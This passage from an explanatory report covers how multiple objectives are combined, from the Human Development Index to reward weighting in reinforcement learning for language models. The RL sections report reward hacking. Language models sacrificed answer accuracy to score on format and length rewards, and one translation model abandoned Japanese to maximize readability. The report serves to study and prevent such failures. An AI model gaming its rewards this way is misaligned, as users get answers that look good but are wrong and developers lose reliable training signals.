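For Benin, the two values of a year of life are close, at $388 and $339. In a country with the same life expectancy but an income of $110, the arithmetic mean would value a year of life at $11.20 and the geometric mean at 26 cents. An income of $110 is barely above the scale's minimum of $100, so the income index is almost zero. Cobb-Douglas by design puts a very high value on the scarcest objective, which here is money. A post on the World Bank's blog gives the same explanation for Zimbabwe, whose income was very close to the minimum, and suggests that UNDP had set that minimum too high.

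Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead a life they value, and not welfare. An extra dollar greatly expands the capabilities of someone very poor but barely changes those of someone rich. The ratio of 17,000 to 1 between the richest and poorest countries' valuations of a year of life therefore reflects how much income expands capabilities in each country, not how much a life there is worth.

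That reply explains why the value of an extra year of life should rise with income, but it doesn't account for the effect of the reform. The old index already used the logarithm of income, and valued an extra year at about a tenth of income in every country. Average incomes differed by a factor of 460 between the richest and poorest countries, so valuations did too. The reform's switch to a geometric mean raised that factor to 17,000. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion also found it inconsistent that Rodríguez rejected the old index because its trade-offs were constant, yet dismissed the new trade-offs as irrelevant. Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw, but preferred an index that averages a power of each component. With a power between 0 and 1, this index ranks countries the same way as a CES function with σ above 1, so no component is essential.

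The dispute would have been hard to predict from the scores. By Rodríguez's figures, the new formula lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world's. The exchange rates at the edge of the scale changed far more, and an optimizer would exploit those. UNDP chose a σ of 1 because it wanted imperfect substitution. Nobody had measured σ, so an AI designer can't learn from the index what it should be. The useful lesson is to work out an aggregator's exchange rates at extreme levels before adopting it, and to ask whether anyone would accept them.

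UNDP's inequality-adjusted index multiplies each component by 1 − A, where A is Atkinson's measure of inequality at ρ = 0. This replaces the average across people with a geometric mean, so σ is 1 between people as well as between components. For Nepal, the adjustment lowers the score from 0.622 to 0.437. The same problem arises here, because a single adult with no schooling would reduce the whole country's education component to zero. UNDP therefore adds one year to everybody's schooling before it computes the inequality.

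### Nature and manufactured goods

Environmental economists have debated substitution for decades as a choice between weak and strong sustainability. Under weak sustainability, a generation may run down forests and fisheries if it leaves enough machines, knowledge and buildings in their place. Under strong sustainability, it must preserve some natural stocks, either for their own sake or because nothing else can perform their function. The ecological economist Herman Daly pointed out that more fishing boats don't help once the fish are gone.

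In a CES aggregator of manufactured goods and nature, the dividing line is again σ = 1. If σ is at least 1, enough growth in manufactured goods can offset any partial loss of nature, so weak sustainability in this sense doesn't require perfect substitution. At exactly σ = 1, however, no amount of growth can offset a total loss. If σ is below 1, the remaining nature limits welfare no matter how much manufactured goods grow.

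Economists can't observe σ directly for things like clean air or wild birds, which people don't buy in shops, but they can infer it from how much people say they would pay. By the exchange-rate formula in the first section, if the amount of nature stays fixed while people's consumption of other things rises by 1%, the amount they will pay for a little more nature rises by 1/σ percent. A meta-analysis of valuation studies by Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2023) estimated this increase at about 0.78%, with a 95% range from 0.6% to 1.0%, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.3, with a range from 1.0 to 1.7.

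Unfortunately, this range covers the values of σ where differences matter most. If nature deserved 10% of spending and disappeared entirely, people would keep 85% of total value at a σ of 1.7, 69% at 1.3, and nothing at 1.0. The studies also cover ordinary changes, such as a cleaner river or a larger park, and they lump together services with very different substitutes, such as a lake, which a swimming pool can partly replace, and breathable air, which nothing can. An AI system advising on land use could reasonably use such an estimate to weigh moderate gains and losses, but not to decide whether an ecosystem may vanish.

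### Adding up the parts of a good life

Many philosophical accounts divide value into parts, which may be people, moments of a life, possible futures or separate goods, and then add them up. Critics object that value often isn't additive, since one bad element can spoil a whole evening and two good things together may be worth far more than the sum of their separate values.

The objection is stronger for some of these sums than for others. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supports adding over possible futures, weighted by probability, and one by John Harsanyi supports adding over people. Both start from conditions that many people, though not all, find reasonable. Neither implies that one person's utility is a sum over goods or moments, so it is consistent to add across people and take a minimum within each life. The order of these two steps can matter as much as σ. Suppose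 one camp resident has 100 days of water and no food, and another has 100 days of food and no water. Taking each person's minimum and then adding gives 0, while adding up the water and the food first and then taking the minimum gives 100.

The Human Development Index combines national averages, so it can't show whether the same people lack health, schooling and income. UNDP acknowledges that even its inequality-adjusted index can't show this. That would require data on all three for each individual from a single survey, which many countries don't have.

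Thomas Hurka argued in *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987) that a life with several kinds of achievement can be better than one devoted to a single kind. If someone has accomplished a lot in science but neglected friendship, a little more friendship is worth more than a little more science. In this report's terms, σ between such goods is finite. A finite σ doesn't by itself imply that people should spread their time evenly, since many skills reward long concentration. The best plan also depends on the shape of the frontier, as it did for the musician who chose between piano and violin.

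Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend Strong Pareto, the condition that one thing is better than another overall if it is better on some dimension and at least as good on all the others. The minimum violates this condition because more food doesn't raise the camp's score while water is the shorter stock. Cobb-Douglas satisfies it when every level is above zero, but violates it at zero, because extra food adds nothing for a camp without water. Anyone who takes a minimum over real dimensions of value must therefore either reject Strong Pareto or break ties by looking at the other levels.

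An AI designer could use Strong Pareto to check a proposed objective, and Hurka's argument as a reason to doubt a plain sum of achievements. But both works are compatible with σ = 0.5 and with σ = 5, and a strong optimizer would produce very different outcomes under those two values.

### Learning the aggregator from choices

If theory doesn't settle σ, past decisions might. Suppose a policy maker gives two people equal weight and must choose between a policy that leaves one with 10 units of well-being and the other with 100, and a policy that gives both the same amount. If the policy maker prefers 10 and 100 to 30 each, σ must be above 0.93. If they would also rather have 40 each than 10 and 100, σ must be below 1.57, so two well-chosen questions can narrow the range considerably.

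Pardeshi and colleagues, who study how to infer a power mean, have in mind cases such as the pandemic, when health officials made thousands of decisions about schools, restaurants and masks. If the officials were roughly maximizing some aggregate of people's well-being, one could try to recover it from their choices. The number of comparisons needed grows with log d, where d is the number of people, if the weights are known, and with d log d if they aren't. If the policy maker instead gives each outcome a numerical score and the weights are known, the amount of data needed doesn't grow with d.

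The logarithmic result holds because, for a given pair of outcomes, the preferred one can switch only a limited number of times as the exponent changes. If a fraction q of the comparisons is wrong at random, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2q)², which is 1.6 when 10% are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

In absolute terms, the guarantees require a lot of data. For 18 people, the theorem guarantees predictions within 10 percentage points of the best achievable accuracy, with 95% confidence, after about 4 million comparisons if the weights are known and about 300 million if they are not. These are worst-case bounds, and real problems usually need far fewer comparisons. Still, no official makes 4 million decisions, so in practice one would need simulations to judge whether the data are sufficient.

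The method also requires each person's utility from each outcome, on a scale that allows comparison between people. In the food donation example, earlier researchers had estimated these utilities from people's answers. Pardeshi and colleagues then chose the exponent and weights themselves and simulated the choices. Their experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover a power mean when the choices follow one, but not that real decision makers use one. If an official followed another rule, such as guaranteeing everybody a fixed minimum and then maximizing the sum above it, the method would still return the best-fitting exponent.

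*Optimal Voting* (2026) takes the exponent as given and looks for the voting rule that yields the highest expected welfare under that power mean. This is useful to a group that already agrees on how to trade one member's interests against another's, but it doesn't help with choosing the exponent.

Of the approaches here, learning from choices comes closest to something an AI system could use directly, because it produces an aggregator the system can maximize. It suits a system that will choose among options similar to those people have already compared, such as which charity should receive the next delivery of food. For a system that can reach far more extreme outcomes, people would have to compare those outcomes too, and they would be judging situations none of them has experienced.

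## Weighted sums in reinforcement learning

Designers of reinforcement learning systems rarely try to measure people's σ. Most add rewards with fixed weights, which sets σ to infinity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes these linear scalarizations as "by far the most popular" for decision problems with several objectives. Developers of large language models also do this. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach to training on several rewards, such as correctness, brevity and format, as summing them and training on the total.

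The main attraction is convenience. A reinforcement learning agent follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It collects rewards over an *episode*, which may be a game, a delivery or a single answer to a user, and its *return* is the episode's total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. With two objectives there are two returns, and because averages and sums can be taken in any order,

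w₁ · E(ΣR₁) + w₂ · E(ΣR₂) = E(Σ(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂))

where E is the average over episodes and Σ adds up the steps. The designer can therefore combine the rewards at each step and use any algorithm built for a single reward. Cobb-Douglas and the minimum don't allow this.

### Corners of the set of behaviours

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect of a single reward geometrically. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, each policy can be represented as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each list is a point, and the points for all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which never choose at random. A policy's average return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so it is linear on the polytope,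 and at least one corner always achieves the maximum.

A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the same holds for it. Suppose a drone supplies the relief camp and can bring 3 units of water, 3 units of food, or 1 unit of each per day. These numbers come from an abstract example in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014). If the weight on water is even slightly above one half, the best policy is to bring only water. If the weights are equal, every mixture of water days and food days scores 1.5 a day, so a balanced supply scores no better than water alone.

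A corner of the polytope can leave every objective above its lowest level, in which case it is not a corner solution. For example, if the drone could also bring 2 units of each, that would be the best choice for any weight on water between one third and two thirds.

Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope to explain Goodhart's law. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a proxy with slightly wrong weights points at a small angle to the true reward. As long as the angle is below 90 degrees, training on the proxy at first improves the return under both rewards. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true return. In simulations of small environments, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Given a bound on the angle between the two rewards, a rule that stopped training early prevented every such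 fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### Behaviours that no weights select

A weighted sum can't select a point inside a dent in the frontier, as the musician's choice between piano and violin showed. If the drone must do the same thing every day, bringing 1 unit of each is such a point. No other option it then has is at least as good on both objectives, but with any weights, this option scores 1 and one of the other two scores at least 1.5. The survey gives a similar case in which the owner of some mining equipment prefers a site with a little of two minerals to richer sites with only one. If no weights would select that site, the owner must be using some other aggregator.

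The dent disappears if the drone is allowed to vary what it brings. Alternating between water and food gives an average of 1.5 of each, which beats bringing 1 of each as long as a reward tomorrow is worth more than half as much as the same reward today. In general, a designer can build the whole frontier by mixing policies that are optimal for weighted sums, so dents matter mainly when the designer rules out randomness and alternation. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability, and the survey points out that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be wrong.

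In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give dents as a reason not to train language models on fixed weights. This argument is weaker than it looks because language models normally sample their answers at random. Choosing between two models at random for each question is itself a policy, so the full set of achievable averages has no dents. Lu and colleagues add that the objectives depend on a network's parameters in a non-convex way. That can stop training from finding a good compromise, but it doesn't create dents in the set of achievable averages.

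### Average outcomes and single episodes

Suppose a policy flips a fair coin in each episode and achieves either (1, 0) or (0, 1) on its two objectives. The average on each objective is 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. But the minimum is 0 in every episode, so the average minimum is 0. A Cobb-Douglas function also gives a positive value when applied to the averages and 0 in every episode. An equally weighted sum gives 0.5 either way, so a designer who uses one never has to decide whether to maximize the function of the averages or the average of the function.

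*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains when each version fits. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and average delay, so it should aggregate the averages. A patient who undergoes a treatment once should look at the average of the aggregated outcomes. Either version could suit the commuter in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), who might want to balance speed, cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one. Alternating between water and food is fine if the drone always serves the same camp and the supplies keep, but if every delivery goes to a different camp, half the camps get no water.

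Applying a CES aggregator to each objective's average across episodes gives a score at least as high as the average of the per-episode scores, because CES aggregators are concave. A designer who looks only at averages can therefore miss a sacrifice that occurs in every episode.

A third option is to aggregate at every step and add up the results. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the difference with three workers who share three tasks, each of which exposes whoever does it to a toxic substance. Skilled workers absorb less. Ignoring random variation, the most toxic task gives the most skilled worker a dose of 17.5 a day and the least skilled a dose of 56. The paper's measure of daily safety falls most steeply around a dose of 25, so it is higher when the most skilled worker does this task. Over a 30-day month that worker's dose adds up to 525, while the monthly measure falls most steeply around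 400. If each worker keeps the same task all month, the paper's monthly formula gives 1.92 out of 3 when the most skilled worker has the most toxic task, and 1.98 when the least skilled has it and the other two swap the remaining tasks. The monthly measure is S-shaped, so more exposure barely lowers the score of a worker already far above 400. A nonlinear rule like this one can therefore also give a higher score when the harm is concentrated on one person.

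### What a single reward can express

The standard reward in reinforcement learning is *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. The survey shows why such a reward doesn't suit maximizing the minimum of several objectives. Suppose a camp can receive either 4 units each of water and food, or 5 units of food alone. If it already has 3 units of each, the first delivery is better because it raises the lower stock to 7, while the second leaves it at 3. If it has 5 units of water and no food, the second is better because it raises the lower stock to 5 instead of 4. The right action depends on past rewards, which a Markovian reward ignores unless the state records them.

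Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result for goals that depend on the average returns of several rewards. They count a single Markovian reward as expressing such a goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does, in the same environment. Only goals that amount to a weighted sum pass this test. Outside trivial cases, no single Markovian reward can express any of these goals:

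- maximize the lowest of the average returns
- maximize the returns in order of priority, using each one only to break ties among those above it
- meet as many thresholds as possible, one for each return
- maximize one return, subject to a threshold on another

The polytope helps explain the result because any Markovian reward is linear on it, so policies with the same score form a flat slice. Under the minimum, the sets of equal-scoring policies have a kink, and under a CES aggregator with a finite σ above zero they are curved. Cobb-Douglas is the CES case with σ = 1, so a Markovian reward can't represent it either, except where the objectives can't really be traded against each other.

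The theorem depends heavily on the requirement that the reward rank every policy correctly. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markovian reward could do so for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger requirement because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. This is a good reason, but because the theorem relies on the stronger requirement, it doesn't rule out reaching a balanced policy by training on weighted sums whose weights change during training.

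The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, but a designer can add running totals of each reward to the state and give any function of those totals as the reward at the end of the episode. This works for goals about single episodes, although according to the survey, the number of states may become too large to handle. It doesn't work for goals about averages across episodes, because the average can't be determined from a single episode.

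Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to Harsanyi's theorem on adding up people's utilities. But their theorem starts from a format for rewards rather than from conditions on what people should prefer, so it gives no reason to think that anyone should want a weighted sum.

### When format and length crowd out accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems with three rewards: one for a correct final answer, one for the required format and one for staying within a length budget. Each reward was between 0 and 1, and all three had equal weight, so the total could reach 3. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

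Subtracting accuracy from the total reward shows that format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The model gained about four points on these two for each point of accuracy it lost, and an equally weighted sum rises with any trade better than one for one. None of the three rewards was faulty, but a short, well-formatted wrong answer scored 2, one point more than a correct answer that was long and badly formatted.

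A correct answer that was also short and well formatted would have scored 3, so maximizing the sum required accuracy wherever such an answer was possible. Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to format and length being easier to learn. Once most of the model's attempts are short and wrong, it has few correct ones to learn from, and training gets stuck.

Yuan and colleagues compared fixed weights with a method that adjusts the weights during training. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged over three sets of competition problems. Each of the last four columns combines the three scores in a different way.

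| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 40.2 | 25.6 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 37.5 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 60.7 |

With fixed weights, the model loses a third of its accuracy but still scores higher than the adaptive-weight model on the arithmetic mean and even on the geometric mean. The adaptive-weight model scores higher on the harmonic mean and the minimum. If the three scores count equally, it scores higher once σ falls below about 0.7. It also scores higher on a weighted arithmetic mean if accuracy gets slightly more than half the weight. Anyone who thinks the fixed-weight model is worse must therefore believe either that the three scores are poor substitutes or that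 accuracy matters more than the other two combined.

These comparisons all combine averages, but a user who asks one question gets one answer. Another measure, ignoring length, is the share of answers that were both correct and well formatted. For fixed weights, this can't exceed the 37.5% that were correct. For adaptive weights, 86.6% of answers on the easiest problem set were correct and 93.2% were well formatted, so at least 79.8% were both. The same calculation gives at least 38.2% on the second set and possibly none on the hardest, for an average of at least 39.3%. The adaptive model therefore gave more answers that met both requirements, however the successes overlapped. This comparison doesn't depend on σ, because an answer that fails either requirement isn't counted.

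The adaptive method raises the weight of an objective when its average lags behind the others, when it fluctuates a lot, or when it has stopped improving. The first rule makes the exchange rate between objectives respond to scarcity, as it does under an aggregator with a finite σ. At any one step, though, the same weights apply to every answer, so a tidy wrong answer can still score higher than an untidy correct one.

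Giving accuracy a fixed extra weight helped less. With twice the weight on accuracy as on each of the other two objectives, the trained model reached an accuracy of 45.9, still ten points below the untrained model.

Fixed weights don't always cause this kind of damage. The accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' second model rose from only 8.5 to 15.9 with fixed equal weights and to 18.6 with adaptive ones. When the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to improve together, Qwen3-4B's average score was 78.9 with fixed weights and 79.5 with adaptive ones. Lu and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Halving the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 left average accuracy at about 83% in their main setup. A policy trained on a weighted sum can give up accuracy, but it does so only if the other rewards compete with accuracy.

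### Scale dominance in GRPO

The training algorithm caused part of the damage in Yuan and colleagues' main experiment, which used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models. With the same three rewards and equal fixed weights, accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under a variant called GDPO, and 54.3 under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. The GDPO and PPO scores are still slightly below the untrained model's 55.9.

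Under GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards and computes an *advantage*, which determines how much more or less likely to make that answer:

advantage = (answer's total reward − group's mean total) / standard deviation of the group's totals

This normalizes the total but not the separate rewards, so a reward that varies a lot dominates the result. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that if a reward is uncorrelated with the others and the group is large, its correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total's. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1. Their correlations with the advantage are then 0.20 and 0.98, even though the designer weighted them equally.

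Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured translation quality and the other measured readability, and the readability reward varied more. A Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate AI judge preferred this model's output to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. The judge preferred two other models trained the same way to their untrained versions, in 66% and 53% of comparisons.

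The remedy is to normalize each reward within the group before adding them up:

advantage = (R₁ − mean of R₁)/(standard deviation of R₁) + (R₂ − mean of R₂)/(standard deviation of R₂)

Both correlations in the example then become 0.71. Multiplying a reward by 10 no longer changes anything, so a reward's units no longer affect its weight. With this change, the judge preferred the Llama model to its untrained version in 68.8% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues' GDPO uses the same step, then normalizes the result again across the training batch to keep its scale steady as the number of rewards grows.

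GDPO also keeps information that GRPO discards. Suppose the model writes two answers and there are two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer passes neither and the other passes one, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other passes both, GRPO assigns the same advantages, whereas GDPO doubles them to −1.41 and 1.41 because it normalizes each reward separately. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%.

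### Compensation in GDPO

Normalizing rewards equalizes their influence, but they are still summed, so an answer that is two standard deviations below its group's mean on format and two above on length gets the same advantage as one that is average on both. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) criticizes GDPO for this and replaces its averaging across rewards with a soft minimum.

Normalization also changes the exchange rate between objectives, largely regardless of how much each one is needed. With 16 answers and a pass-or-fail reward, the normalized gap between passing and failing is about 1.9 if half the answers pass and 4 if only one does. The larger gap helps an objective that the model rarely achieves, but it gives the same boost to one that the model has nearly mastered, because the gap is also 4 if all answers but one pass. *SAW* (2026) argues that noise from rewards that have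 almost stopped improving interferes with learning the others. Its method adjusts each reward's weight according to how much the reward varies relative to its average, which improved results under both GRPO and GDPO.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, a gain in one reward could still compensate for a loss in another. They rewarded models for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, was 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. The share of answers over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% after GRPO and 0.2% after GDPO.

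Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. The share of overlong AIME answers clearly rose only when the weight fell to 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. Another reason may be that a weighted sum's optimum jumps from one corner to another instead of moving gradually.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers did help. A correct answer then scores 2 if it is short and 1 if it is long, while a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, so correctness is essential in each answer. With GDPO, this scheme raised the larger model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its level before training, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit.

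Such a reward doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which concerns goals defined on average returns. Here the designer combines the scores of each answer and then averages over answers, and an ordinary reward can express any function of a single answer's scores. Applying a nonlinear rule later in the calculation can be harder. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried combining the separate objectives inside PPO with a smooth maximum, but this failed because the result was no longer a valid advantage. When all the scores arrive together at the end of an answer, as they do in these experiments, a designer can avoid this problem by multiplying them or taking their minimum before computing the advantage.

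## The minimum and its veto problem

If the minimum of several scores is 10, every objective scores at least 10, because gains elsewhere can't make up for a shortfall in the lowest. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, since ten objectives can average 50 with one of them at zero. A low σ gives a guarantee that weakens as the list grows. With n equally weighted objectives and σ = 0.5, the lowest can be barely above 1/n of the score, so a score of 10 across 100 objectives guarantees only 0.1 for the worst of them. The minimum's guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the list, but any objective the designer left out still falls to its floor.

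The same property causes the *veto problem*. Only the lowest objective affects the score, so one that is stuck, badly scaled or noisy can keep all the others from having any effect.

### Stuck objectives

Suppose an agent is scored by the minimum of three objectives and cannot raise the third above 2. Then (9, 9, 2) and (2, 2, 2) both score 2, so the agent has no reason to keep the first two at 9. If keeping them there carries even a slight penalty, it will let them fall to 2.

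This case is also an exception to Skalse and Abate's theorem about Markovian rewards. If one reward has the lowest average return under every policy, maximizing the minimum means maximizing that reward alone.

A stuck objective can also stop a model from learning another one. Suppose a designer trains a language model with GRPO on the minimum of two pass-or-fail rewards, one for correctness and one for format. If a question is so hard that every answer in the group is wrong, every answer scores zero, and the model learns nothing about format from that question, even though its format could have improved.

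*Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the lowest levels first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. It ranks (9, 9, 2) above (2, 2, 2), but it also ranks (2.01, 2.01, 2.01) above (9, 9, 2), giving up 13.98 units on two objectives to gain 0.01 on the third. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe this priority as absolute, because leximin puts any gain to a worse-off person, however small, ahead of any benefit to better-off people. Leximin is also awkward to use in training, because no single number can reproduce its ranking when levels vary continuously.

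A designer could instead add a small bonus for the total, for example by scoring outcomes as the minimum plus 0.01 times the sum. Then (9, 9, 2) scores 2.20, (2.01, 2.01, 2.01) scores 2.07 and (2, 2, 2) scores 2.06, which is a sensible order. But the bonus brings back a finite exchange rate. If the lowest objective falls by 1, a combined rise of 101 in the others restores the score, and an optimizer that can raise them by thousands will make that trade.

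Another remedy is to measure each objective as a share of the highest level it can reach. The third objective is then at 100% and no longer holds down the score. This works only if the designer knows that level. An objective that only looks stuck would also be scored at 100%, even though it could still improve.

### Small chances of a repair

The agent's behaviour can become stranger if the stuck objective might still improve. Starting from (9, 9, 2), suppose a project would cut the first two objectives to 2.1, with a one-in-a-million chance of raising the third to 9. The expected minimum rises from 2 to 2.0000001, so an agent that maximizes it will accept the project.

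Armstrong makes a general argument of this kind in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, using the tradable and necessary variables from the section on wrong aggregators. If a necessary variable, such as the existence of conscious minds, falls to zero, the tradable ones are worth nothing. The essay also adds a third class, which includes suffering, of variables that could be disastrous if they became very negative.

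The agent knows how many variables in each class really matter, but not which ones. For each possible selection,

utility = (sum of the tradable variables) × (1 if every necessary variable is above zero, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over the potentially disastrous variables v)

Armstrong compares two ways of handling the uncertainty. A Bayesian agent maximizes the average utility over all selections. If n of the N candidates are necessary, letting any one candidate fall below zero multiplies the expected value of the first term by 1 − n/N. A conservative agent maximizes the lowest utility over all selections, so it treats every candidate as necessary, even if only one in a trillion trillion is.

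The difference is greatest when one candidate is already below zero. Suppose one of ten candidates is really necessary, the tradable variables add up to 1,000, and we ignore the potentially disastrous variables. The conservative agent values this state at zero, while the Bayesian agent values it at 900 because there is a 90% chance that the failed candidate isn't the necessary one.

If each agent is offered a one-in-a-million chance of repairing the variable, the Bayesian agent will give up at most about 0.0001 of the 1,000 for it. For a certain repair, it would give up at most 100. The conservative agent will let the tradable variables fall to just above zero for the same one-in-a-million chance, because any chance of a positive worst case is better than none.

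Armstrong argues that if we have a reason to expect a minimum to protect against trade-offs nobody has thought of, we can use that reason to improve the Bayesian average. We would ask how bad the overlooked problem would be and how much we would give up to avoid it. Armstrong says this argument is "not fully proven" and allows that minimums may be safer in practice if people make mistakes when writing down all their preferences.

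That concession matters when nobody can estimate n/N. If a designer thinks a variable has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being necessary when the true chance is 1 in 2, the Bayesian agent will give it up for slightly more than a 0.01% gain in the tradable variables. A conservative agent would refuse. The minimum is therefore easiest to defend when the list of necessary variables is short and all of them are still above zero. Once one has fallen to zero and is hard to restore, the minimum gives the agent no reason to preserve anything else.

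### Units

Under a minimum, the choice of units determines which objective is the bottleneck. If the relief camp has 10 days of water and 100 days of food, water is the lower stock. If somebody records food in months instead, its level is 3.3 and food becomes the lower stock. With a budget of 100 and both prices at 1 per day of supply, the agency would buy 3.2 days of water and 96.8 days of food. Under Cobb-Douglas, the change of unit would make no difference because it multiplies every score by the same constant.

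Dividing each stock by the camp's daily use solves the problem for water and food, but objectives such as honesty and helpfulness have no natural unit. The scores that reward models give a language model's answers also have no natural zero. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between two answers to the same question, and adding 3 to every score changes none of those comparisons.

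This matters more for a minimum than for an average. Suppose two judges score two answers:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5 | 8 |
| Judge B | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 7 |
| Minimum | 5 | 6 |
| Mean if B scores everything 3 lower | 5 | 5.5 |
| Minimum if B scores everything 3 lower | 5 | 3 |

The second answer has the higher mean either way, but the first now has the higher minimum, although judge B's opinion of the two hasn't changed.

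Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore put judges on a common scale before combining them, using data kept separate from the final test. They warn that a judge can still be too harsh or too lenient on a particular question. This error doesn't change which answer to that question has the highest mean score, but it can determine which judge's score is the minimum.

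### Measurement error

Suppose that several objectives are all truly at zero and an agent measures each with an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The lowest reading will average about −1.5 with 10 objectives and −2.5 with 100, because every additional objective is another chance for an unusually low reading. As the number of objectives, n, grows, the expected lowest reading approaches −√(2 ln n), by the same classical result that Afrin and Shihab use for the highest of many errors.

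The agent can then easily work on the wrong objective. In the last column of the next table, the true value of one objective is 2 units below all the others, and the errors are the same as before.

| Number of objectives | Average lowest reading if all are truly at zero | Chance that the truly lowest objective has the lowest reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 | 92% |
| 10 | −1.54 | 67% |
| 100 | −2.51 | 32% |

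With 100 objectives and one reading of each, the agent would correctly identify the bottleneck 32% of the time. Averaging four readings of each objective before taking the minimum raises this to 91%. The errors must be independent, though, since repeating a biased measurement reproduces the bias.

When the readings are several judges' scores of the same answer, the minimum also penalizes disagreement. With five judges and independent errors, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true quality. An answer of quality 5 whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 therefore gets about 3.84, while an answer of quality 4 whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 gets about 3.88. Penalizing answers of doubtful quality is useful, but it can also favor a mediocre answer that is easy to judge over a better one that is harder to judge.

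### Rawls, Harsanyi and the two tyrannies

Philosophers and economists have had a similar dispute about people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defended the *difference principle*, under which inequalities in goods such as income and wealth are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. He asked which principles people would choose in an "original position", where they don't know their place in society. He argued that they should follow the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome.

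Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, objected that this rule leads to absurd decisions. In one example, a person in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin requires the person to stay in New York. As in Armstrong's example, a tiny probability outweighs everything else. Harsanyi also objected that Rawls's theory discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone fortunate in some way, such as in health or artistic talent. He argued that people in the original position should maximize expected utility, which leads to a form of utilitarianism.

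Rawls replied that the difference principle was meant for society's basic institutions, not for small-scale decisions. A designer whose agent applies a minimum to every decision can't give that reply. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement comes from different moral ideals, not from a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's version of the original position, which leaves out probabilities, represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. Harsanyi's version gives each person an equal chance of being anyone, and so represents an impersonal point of view.

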